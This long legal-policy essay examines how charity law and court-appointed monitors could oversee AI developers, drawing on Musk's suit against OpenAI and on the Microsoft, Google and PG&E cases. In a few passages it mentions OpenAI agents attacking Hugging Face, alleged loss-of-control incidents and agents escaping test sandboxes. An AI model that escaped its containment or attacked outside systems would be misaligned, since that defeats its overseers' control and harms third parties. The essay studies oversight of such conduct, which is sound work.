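A plaintiff who proves a breach can ask for an accounting, a full record of what happened to the assets. The court can then order whoever took the assets to return them. It can also remove directors, cancel a transaction or, in extreme cases, dissolve the charity and give its remaining assets to another with a similar purpose.

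### Hershey, the Trump Foundation and the NRA

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, put most of his fortune in trust for a boarding school for poor children in Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust controlled 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and its Hershey shares made up more than half its assets. That summer the trustees tried to sell the company to spread their risk, as trustees normally should. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, argued that a sale could devastate the town of Hershey, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction in early September. The trustees abandoned the sale two weeks later, turning down $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

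Charity law can stop a very large transaction within weeks. But Hershey had set up the trust to support the school, not to protect jobs in the town, and Fisher was running for governor. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, two legal scholars, estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost the trust about $850 million.

The case against the Donald J. Trump Foundation was simpler. New York's attorney general sued it in June 2018, accusing Trump of letting his presidential campaign control donations meant for veterans and of using the foundation's money to settle claims against his businesses. The foundation agreed that December to dissolve under court supervision. In November 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million, and eight charities received that money and the foundation's remaining $1.8 million or so. The foundation had no staff, so closing it disrupted very little. Dissolving OpenAI's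 nonprofit would be a poor way to make AI safer, because it could remove the only shareholder with a duty to the public.

Judges are also reluctant to close a large organisation. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleging that its executives had diverted tens of millions of dollars. Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in 2022 because the alleged wrongs had mostly harmed the group and its members, not the public.

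In February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's long-time leader, had cost it $5.4 million, of which he had repaid about a fifth. The judge, Joel Cohen, barred him for ten years from running the group but declined to appoint a monitor to oversee its finances. Cohen thought a monitor would be expensive and disruptive, and he worried about the government intruding on a political organisation. An AI developer could also object to the expense, but it would struggle to show that a monitor checking its computer security was interfering with political speech.

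### OpenAI's turn towards profit

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted to control it, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI set up the for-profit arm in 2019, under the nonprofit's control and with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion in it between 2019 and 2023.

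In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and two directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Fortune (2025) reported that the episode alarmed investors, who realised that a board with a duty to humanity might act against their financial interests. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business.

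The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, were already reviewing its plans when a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations urged California to act. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced a revised plan that would keep the nonprofit in control. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) rejected the petition's accusations in a letter to California's attorney general, writing that it was complying with the law and would continue to do so.

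OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the corporation, then worth roughly $130 billion, and gave up its right to profits above the old cap.

### What Musk asked for

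Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case and sued again in federal court that August. The 93-page *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) made dozens of claims, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers chose three for an early trial because of their public importance. In those claims, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

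Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had betrayed it by moving the nonprofit's staff and inventions into a company that made them rich. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They added that the nonprofit's stake had grown to roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

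The argument that gifts to OpenAI carried no binding conditions weakens a donor's case more than an attorney general's. Musk had to prove that his gifts carried such a condition, while an attorney general could rely on the purpose in OpenAI's founding documents, whatever Musk and Altman had written to each other.

Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to unwind the for-profit company. News reports gave the total as either $134 billion or $150 billion. Musk's expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. That was the top of a range that Musk's lawyers set out in January 2026, with up to $109 billion from OpenAI and $25 billion from Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Michigan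 Public and Goldman, 2026) gave $150 billion without a calculation, and that figure may be a rounded or updated version of Wazzan's total.

The nonprofit would have gained less than even the smaller sum. It owned about 26% of the company, so a $109 billion payment from the company would have cut the value of the nonprofit's shares by about $28 billion, leaving it roughly $81 billion better off. The payment also wouldn't have changed how OpenAI tested its models. Restoring the nonprofit's full control might have, but a judge would have been very reluctant to undo deals that investors had relied on for years.

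### A verdict about dates

Neither attorney general took Musk's side. Kathy Jennings of Delaware told the court that she was conducting her own investigation, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Rob Bonta of California, whom Musk had named as a party, asked to be dismissed from the case (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk a preliminary injunction against the restructuring, largely because it was too uncertain whether his gifts had created a trust. OpenAI finished restructuring before the trial.

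The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and included 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Molo questioned Brockman about a journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Toner and McCauley explained why they had dismissed Altman.

The jurors heard less about the dangers of AI. Gonzalez Rogers did not let Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, tell them that AGI might cause human extinction, because she thought it would prejudice them. In a charity case, those dangers matter only if they help show whether the defendants kept to the charity's purpose.

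Because Musk was asking for equitable remedies, the nine jurors served only as advisers. The judge had split the trial into a liability phase, in which the jury would advise her, and a remedies phase, which she would hear without the jury (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

On 18 May the jurors unanimously found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the claim was barred if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before 5 August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019.

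Musk's emails may have hurt him on this point. In September 2017 he told Altman he had "had enough", apparently because the others were thinking of abandoning the nonprofit structure. The message supports his account of what he wanted OpenAI to be, but also suggests he saw the change coming.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on Wazzan's figure or on whether Altman and Brockman should lose their posts. Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the jury reached its verdict for OpenAI, and the hearing never resumed. The verdict was advisory, but she immediately adopted it as the court's own finding, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

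The jury answered only the question about timing, and no one decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless told reporters that the jury had rejected Musk's stories and that OpenAI was still a mission-driven nonprofit.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Molo planned to ask permission to appeal before the court dealt with the remaining claims. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Musk's chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn a finding of fact supported by evidence.

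Musk lost because he sued too late, but the state may still have time to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so a claim about the 2019 company would probably not expire until 2029. The trial also put years of OpenAI's internal messages and financial details on the public record, where state lawyers can use them.

### What the attorneys general obtained

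Jennings and Bonta announced in October 2025 that they would not oppose the restructuring. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions set out in a statement by Delaware and in a signed agreement with California, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). According to Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), in *Too much chatter*, the two attorneys general had written to OpenAI's board a month earlier about reports linking chatbots to suicides, and had argued that a charity meant to benefit humanity must first avoid harming it.

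The table lists the main terms with their limits. Several of the limits come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group had campaigned against the restructuring but called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | The rule does not expressly cover other decisions, such as lobbying |
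| Safety and Security Committee | It stays in the nonprofit and can require precautions, up to halting a release | The 2024 document that defines its powers is not public |
| Choosing directors | Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Two-thirds of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in 12 months |
| Separate boards | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
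| Notice to California | 21 days' warning before a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of the nonprofit's rights | Bonta would have to go to court to stop the change |

The rule on safety decisions is the most unusual. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance profit against other interests, but OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide questions of safety and security. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it binds future directors too. The committee can also stop a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

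Suppose the committee learns that a new model can break into hospital networks, and a rival plans to release a similar one next week. If the minutes show that it approved the release to protect revenue, it has broken the rule. If its members honestly thought that an early release would help hospitals find their weaknesses first, they have probably complied, even if they were badly wrong. They could also argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research. The rule governs the directors' reasons, which a court will often find hard to discover.

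The overlap between the boards makes this worse. At the time of Musk's trial, they were identical except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the nonprofit's board, and his appointment met the one-year deadline with about six weeks to spare. Two of the 11 directors then owed no duties to the company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of OpenAI published a year after the agreement. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could make the committee favour speed over caution.

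Because the California memorandum is an agreement rather than a consent decree, Bonta could not immediately ask a judge to hold OpenAI in contempt for breaking it. He would first have to sue in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes, and win an order. He reserved all his rights, and his agreement not to object to the restructuring depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If OpenAI misled him about something important, he could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring.

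### Whether anyone has used the terms

As of early December 2026, neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the terms, although both have investigated OpenAI. Bonta opened an inquiry in September after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, noted that he had signed a binding safety agreement with the company the year before. Jennings's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

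When California Attorney General Bonta sued in November, he named the nonprofit as a defendant and filed in the court that the memorandum designates. But he brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, not under charity law. He probably chose the Unfair Competition Law because it offers civil penalties and lets him prove that a promise about safety was misleading without proving what the directors were thinking when they made a decision.

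Bonta could still use the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised his office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. He now alleges that OpenAI has withheld details of its loss-of-control incidents, which might breach that promise. The safety committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so state lawyers could ask what it knew about the security of OpenAI's tests before July, and whether it put the mission first.

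Some groups think Bonta should have acted much sooner. Around the time of Musk's trial, Teri Olle of Economic Security California called on him to revisit the agreement, in a statement published by the Economic Security Project. Russell reported in the *Sacramento Bee* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes Olle's organisation, also asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras as self-dealing. The *Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and notes that Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras.

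Courts have centuries of experience with self-dealing. A judge can examine whether the conflicted directors stayed out of the decision and whether OpenAI paid a fair price, and can cancel the contract or make those directors repay their gains. These remedies would protect the charity's money, but the company could buy the same chips elsewhere and train the same models.

The *Report Card* is less reliable on safety. It treats proper staffing of the safety committee as a requirement of the memorandum, but the memorandum has no such term. A committee of part-time directors with almost no staff could therefore comply with the memorandum and still be unable to check much of what OpenAI's engineers told it.

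### How far charity law reaches

Charity law can govern AI risk only where a developer holds charitable assets or answers to a charity. Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a company weigh its public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic did not set it up as a charity, so an attorney general lacks the power over it that he or she would have over a charity. Founders who watched OpenAI spend two years in court and in negotiations with two states may also decide never to start as a nonprofit.

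Even for OpenAI, the law protects the mission, which is not quite the same as protecting the public. A reckless test may well betray a promise to benefit humanity. But a director who sincerely believes that humanity will be safest if OpenAI builds AGI first could approve a great deal of risk to serve that mission. A judge can punish disloyalty or carelessness much more confidently than she can punish a mistaken view about how to make AI benefit humanity.

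The approach also depends heavily on two elected officials. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the 2026 Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general. Such officials may also have goals that have little to do with safety. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. Pennsylvania's attorney general similarly used a school's trust to protect a town's jobs. If a future attorney general chose not to enforce the safety terms, a donor or campaign group would have no clear right to enforce them instead.

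## How courts supervise technical organisations

A judge who orders an AI developer to change how it works must then find out whether the developer has complied. American judges have supervised school districts, prisons, a software company and a power company, sometimes for decades. They usually rely on outsiders to check the facts, and the organisation being supervised controls what those outsiders can see.

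### From order to compliance

If a court orders a developer to keep experimental models off the internet and have staff watch every test, the developer normally has to put somebody in charge of compliance and file regular reports, often under oath. The plaintiff reads the reports, and the order may also let the plaintiff inspect documents and interview employees.

If the plaintiff lacks the expertise to check whether the company obeys the court's order, the judge can appoint a monitor, an outside person or committee, to do so. A special master has more authority and, under the federal rules, can hold hearings, take evidence and recommend rulings, which the judge then reviews. The company often pays for the monitor or master.

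Judges can appoint special masters to help them supervise technical organisations, but they can't delegate the whole task. In 1997 the US government accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by bundling its web browser with Windows. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed a law professor, Lawrence Lessig, as special master to take evidence and propose findings. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed Lessig in 1998, holding that the judge had to decide for himself what the settlement meant, however technical the dispute. Courts have more freedom to use masters once they have ruled and only need to supervise compliance.

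When a monitor finds a problem, the two sides usually negotiate. If that fails, the plaintiff can ask the judge to enforce the order or to hold the company in contempt. Civil contempt normally requires clear and convincing evidence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a company also cannot be held in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order forbade what it did. For example, a developer under an order that covers experimental models might argue that a model its own staff already use every day is no longer experimental.

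A fine that stops when the company complies is civil, but a fine for past disobedience may count as criminal. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union for more than 400 violations of a detailed order about its conduct during a strike. The Supreme Court threw out $52 million of the fines because the union had not had a jury trial. A developer fined for each test it ran without a required observer could raise the same objection.

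### Changing or ending an order

An order ends on the date written into it, or when a judge finds that it has achieved its purpose. Before then, a federal judge can change it if enforcing it as written "is no longer equitable". For sixty years, many courts read a 1932 Supreme Court decision about meatpackers as allowing such changes only when new and unforeseen conditions caused a grievous wrong.

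*Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) set a more flexible test for changing a court order that the parties had agreed to. In 1979 Boston officials had settled a lawsuit over jail conditions by agreeing to build a new jail with one inmate per cell. The number of inmates then grew faster than they expected, and in 1989 the sheriff, Robert Rufo, asked to put two men in 197 of the cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking a change must first show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The judge then considers whether the proposed change is suitably tailored to the new situation. A new fact can count if it makes the order much more burdensome, unworkable or harmful to the public, but usually not if the party expected it when it agreed to the order.

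Suppose our developer ran 200 tests a month when it accepted the order and now runs 200,000. It would have a good case that staff can no longer watch them all, although the plaintiff would answer that any AI company expects to run more tests. If the judge agreed with the developer, a suitably tailored change to the order might let software watch most tests while staff watched the most dangerous ones.

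*Horne v. Flores* (2009) requires courts to consider an order's purpose. A federal judge had ruled in 2000 that the way Arizona funded English teaching for pupils in Nogales broke federal law, and he fined the state when it did too little in response. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the lower courts had focused too much on money and should have asked whether Arizona now met the law's requirements in some other way, such as through better teaching methods. The Court said that continuing to enforce an order is improper once a lasting remedy is in place. Justice Breyer dissented, saying the lower courts had considered these changes and reasonably found them insufficient.

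Much of the reasoning in *Horne* depends on respect for elected state officials, which a company can't claim. But a developer could still argue from *Horne* that results matter more than methods. If there were proof that automated monitoring caught more escapes than night staff did, a judge would have little reason to keep requiring night staff, though the judge should want that proof from someone other than the developer.

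Plaintiffs can also ask a court to change an order. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), an antitrust order had failed to restore competition after ten years, and the Supreme Court said the trial judge could impose stronger measures. In AI cases, plaintiffs might need such changes more than defendants do, because precautions that suit today's models may be too weak for next year's.

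### Fuller, Chayes and their critics

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought courts were badly suited to "polycentric" problems, which have many interdependent parts. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, drafted in 1957 and published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978, compares such a problem to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of its examples is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. How much a museum wants one painting depends on which others it gets, so a judge can't allocate the paintings one at a time.

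Fuller's objection comes from how trials work. Each side presents evidence and arguments on the question the judge will decide. When a problem is polycentric, each possible solution affects different people, and they cannot all argue about every possibility. If a court ordered a developer to spend four more weeks testing each new model, the developer might take engineers away from fixing security holes in models the public already uses. Those models may never have come up at trial.

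Abram Chayes's *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976) is the best-known defence of judges who manage institutions. Chayes pointed out that federal judges were already reorganising schools, prisons and hospitals. In these cases many groups took part, the parties negotiated most of the order, and the judge stayed involved for years, whereas in the traditional lawsuit two parties argue about a past event and the court's involvement ends with the judgment. Chayes thought judges had advantages in this work because they are fairly insulated from politics, have to respond to the evidence in front of them, and can hear from outside experts without a bureaucracy filtering the advice.

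Critics have answered both men. Jeff King, in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008), observed that ordinary cases are polycentric too. A ruling on one tax dispute can affect thousands of businesses outside the case, and nobody thinks judges should refuse to decide tax cases. Fuller had accepted that polycentricity was a matter of degree. Charles Sabel and William Simon argued in 2004 that newer court orders often set a goal, leave the institution to write its own plan and require it to measure and publish the results. Under such orders, the people who understand how the institution works decide what to change.

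Donald Horowitz argued against Chayes in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), saying that judges see only the cases that happen to reach them, which may be unusual, and have no routine way of learning what effects their orders had. In *Democracy by Decree* (2003), Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod described orders that remained in force after the original problem had passed and came under the control of a small group of lawyers, officials and monitors who negotiated in private.

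Fuller's argument seems strongest against an order that would control a developer's whole research programme, as the four nonprofits want. It is much weaker against an order to isolate a test environment, which involves fewer trade-offs. Horowitz's objection applies to both orders, because a judge who has ordered better isolation still needs a way to find out whether it works.

### Microsoft and the documents that took eight years

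In 2001 the D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out an order splitting the company in two. The government settled, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the final judgment in November 2002. Section III.E required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange messages with Microsoft's servers. Rivals could then build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's did, but they needed accurate technical documentation to use the protocols.

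A technical committee of three experts monitored Microsoft's compliance with the judgment. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another and those two chose the third. The government nominated Harry Saal and Franklin Fite nine days after the judgment and Edward Stritter in January 2003, according to the archive Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*. The members had an office on Microsoft's campus and access to source code. They hired engineers, who tested the documentation partly by trying to write working software from it.

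The engineers found many errors, but Microsoft struggled to correct them. In 2006 the Justice Department told the court that Microsoft had been "unable to translate the work of the Technical Committee" into better documentation promptly. Microsoft offered licensees some of its Windows server source code at no extra cost, and the plaintiffs at first considered this constructive. By May 2006 the plaintiffs had decided they needed more time. They asked to extend the protocol terms from 2007 to 2009, with an option to extend them again until November 2012, according to Channel Insider's *Court Asked to Modify Final Judgement Against Microsoft*. Microsoft agreed and began rewriting the documents.

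That was not long enough either, and in 2009 the parties asked for another 18 months. The Justice Department (2011) reported that in January 2011 the committee and an expert for some of the states were still working through a list of known errors, and that in April the plaintiffs judged the documents complete and good enough. The judgment expired on 12 May, by which time terms meant to last five years had been in force for eight and a half.

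The committee deserves some credit for this result. Lawyers reading the documents would probably have missed most of the errors, and Microsoft might have persuaded a judge in 2005 that it had complied. But by the end, smartphones and web services had changed the market that the order was meant to open. The order also did not extend to new complaints. The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2011) records that the states closed one about Windows Server licensing terms because it fell outside the judgment.

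Microsoft needed years to describe accurately how its own software behaved, even though it had hundreds of people working on the documents and was not hiding a danger. A developer that had to document why its models behave as they do would have a much harder task.

### Google's committee

Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and ordered it to change its conduct instead. Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and must share some data with qualified rivals. Mehta told the parties to turn his ruling into a joint draft. "That is when the devil reared its head,"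 he wrote in an opinion, and the final version took another three months.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) creates a technical committee much like Microsoft's, with five members. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each, and those three choose the other two. The committee can interview any Google employee, copy documents, examine systems, and study source code and algorithms. Google pays for all of this, and failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. The judgment lasts six years from February 2026.

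These formal powers are strong, but the committee took months to start using them. The dates below come mostly from the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), which gives the plaintiffs' account.

| Step | Deadline in the judgment | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint the committee | 3 February 2026 | Three members in January, the other two in May |
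| Choose Google's compliance officer | 4 January 2026 | Plaintiffs rejected Google's first candidate and approved another on 26 March |
| Agree terms for seeing source code | None | Google sent a first draft on 14 April, and nobody had signed by 4 May |
| Write model licences for search results and adverts | 4 April 2026 | The judge moved this to 60 days after the last two appointments |
| Give rivals data | None | Late autumn 2026 at the earliest |

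The first three members were not fully at work until 30 March, because the parties spent the winter negotiating contracts covering pay, confidentiality and legal protection. Google reportedly haggled over the members' pay and suggested that they work part-time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request to interview a Google employee who understood the relevant security standards. A month later Google had not named one. It was quicker with licensing documents, producing a first batch four days after the committee demanded them. Mehta had expected the set-up to take a year, so he may not consider the committee late.

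The next dispute was over Google's request that its lawyers receive all the third-party material the committee had considered in making a recommendation. Rivals that want Google's data have to give the committee their business plans. Mehta limited Google's lawyers to material the committee had relied on to support the important parts of a recommendation, because wider access might discourage rivals from speaking to the committee (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Order*, 29 May 2026). Google can ask for more and can still object to any recommendation. In June, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee itself, as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

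By August the arguments had moved on to the committee's staff. The parties proposed that nobody could force staff to testify about their work, and they were still discussing who would pay if a staff member were sued. They also drew up a list of companies that members and staff may not work for until a year after they leave, unless the judge allows it. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026). This protects the committee's independence but presumably makes it harder to recruit AI experts.

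Google appealed, and so did the plaintiffs, who wanted stronger remedies. In May Mehta refused to suspend his order during the appeal. He reasoned that Google faced no irreparable harm yet because data sharing was still months away, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. The committee's slow start contributed to that delay. The plaintiffs must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets data or search results under the order, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

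Both sides later asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the court had not ruled by early December 2026. If Google wins the appeal, the committee may have nothing left to supervise. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google meanwhile told Mehta the plaintiffs' latest proposals went beyond his order.

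### PG&E on probation

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern and central California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people. A jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 a judge fined it $3 million and put it on probation for five years. The case soon passed to Judge William Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's use of pirated books.

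Probation is a criminal sentence, not an equitable remedy, but courts supervise the two in similar ways. PG&E's probation required it to obey the law and accept a monitor, Mark Filip, a former federal judge who worked with a team of lawyers and technical experts. Judge Alsup had more freedom than a judge enforcing an injunction because he could propose new conditions himself.

The original conditions were mainly about gas. In November 2018 a worn hook on a PG&E power line broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Two months later, Alsup proposed that PG&E inspect its whole grid, remove every tree that could fall on a line and switch off any section that was unsafe in high winds, all before the next fire season. PG&E answered that this would cost $75 billion to $150 billion.

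Alsup backed down and in April 2019 instead ordered PG&E to obey the state's rules on clearing trees and follow its own wildfire plan. He also had the monitor make surprise inspections and barred the company from paying dividends until it complied. The inspectors found dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed. In 2020 a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four more people.

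Federal law limits this kind of probation to five years, so PG&E's ended in January 2022. In his final report Alsup wrote that he had to "acknowledge failure" and called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people and destroying nearly 24,000 buildings. He particularly criticised its use of outside contractors to find and clear trees.

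That verdict is a little harsh on the court, because at least 85 of the deaths came before Alsup imposed any conditions about trees, and nobody knows how many fires the later inspections prevented. But the deaths do show that a court supervising a company because of one disaster may be watching the wrong part of the company when the next disaster happens. A monitor who spent three years checking whether a developer's agents could reach the internet might likewise miss a model that helps people make pathogens.

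PG&E also shows how hard it is to threaten a company that the public depends on. Alsup could not shut it down without cutting off electricity to millions of people, and customers might have ended up paying a large fine through their bills.

### Supervising a developer that releases a model every few months

A technical monitor helps most by narrowing the gap in knowledge between the company and the court. Engineers can inspect a sandbox and try to break out of it, which a lawyer can't. But the Microsoft committee had a clear test for documentation, which was whether software written from it worked. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model is safe, and even its developer may not know. PG&E's inspectors could see a dangerous tree from the road, whereas an agent that escapes may leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

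Delay is a bigger problem. Google's committee got its last two members more than five months after the judgment, and a developer that releases a model every three months would have released at least one by then. Once a committee is running, it can examine each new model without a new lawsuit, which at that pace would mean about 24 models over a six-year judgment. Judges could shorten the delay by choosing a group that already tests models and by settling confidentiality and pay in the order. Changing the order under *Rufo* would still take months if the parties disagreed.

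Even an expert monitor can be kept waiting for access. The Google committee's members know a great deal about software, but they could not see the source code until an agreement was in place. Delay usually benefits the company. A court could reverse that incentive by forbidding a developer to release a model until the monitor has had access to it for two weeks, so that each day spent disputing access would postpone the launch. The judge would need good evidence to justify such a rule, and would have to stop the monitor from delaying a launch needlessly.

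People who understand a field well enough to monitor it tend to have worked in it. Two of the five members of Google's technical committee used to work for Microsoft, which runs a rival search engine. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the committee, has an employee of DuckDuckGo, another rival, among its contributors. Frontier AI has even fewer qualified candidates, and many of the best own shares in one of the developers.

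A technical monitor can do little about secrecy and may make it worse, because greater access comes with tighter limits on what it can disclose. Members of Google's committee may not make any public statement about its activities, and its reports are confidential. But the plaintiffs file public status reports, as they did in the Microsoft case, and Alsup put many of his questions to PG&E and the company's answers on the public record. An AI developer would have a better reason for secrecy than Google, since a description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. A court could publish the number and seriousness of escapes without the technical details, so that the public could at least see whether escapes were becoming rarer or less serious.

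Judges are also reluctant to run businesses. In September 2026 a second federal judge declined to break up part of Google, this time its advertising technology, and ordered changes in conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*, even though such changes usually need far more supervision than a sale. A monitor's recommendation may make a judge more confident about details, but the judge still has to decide. If the monitor thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer's scientists disagree, many judges will look for something easier to rule on, such as whether the company followed its own safety policy.

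A frontier developer is easier to supervise than PG&E in one respect. A judge can delay a model's release without taking away a service that people outside the company already depend on.

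## Orders about how software is built and run

A monitor can check whether a developer has obeyed an order only if the order states clearly what the developer must do. Clear terms are fairly easy to write for a duty such as keeping test systems off the internet, but very hard to write for a limit on how capable a model may be. Courts have already approved several orders about how AI products and other software must run, and some of their wording would work in an order against a frontier developer.

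### The rule against vague orders

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe "in reasonable detail" what the defendant must do or stop doing. The order itself must contain this description, so a judge can't refer to the complaint or another document instead. Anyone who risks contempt needs to know beforehand what would count as disobedience.

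The Supreme Court enforced the rule in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). A judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award. When the union's lawyer asked what the order meant, the judge replied that the lawyer would have to work it out. The judge later fined the union $100,000 a day for stopping work. The Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding because the order did not identify any act the union had to do or avoid.

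A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to computer security in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of the medical testing company LabMD had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court held that the order was unenforceable. It imagined a contempt hearing at which the FTC's expert testified that a reasonable programme needed some particular measure and LabMD's expert disagreed. The order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them, so the judge would be writing the rule after the alleged breach. An order requiring an AI developer to use "adequate safeguards" would have the same fault.

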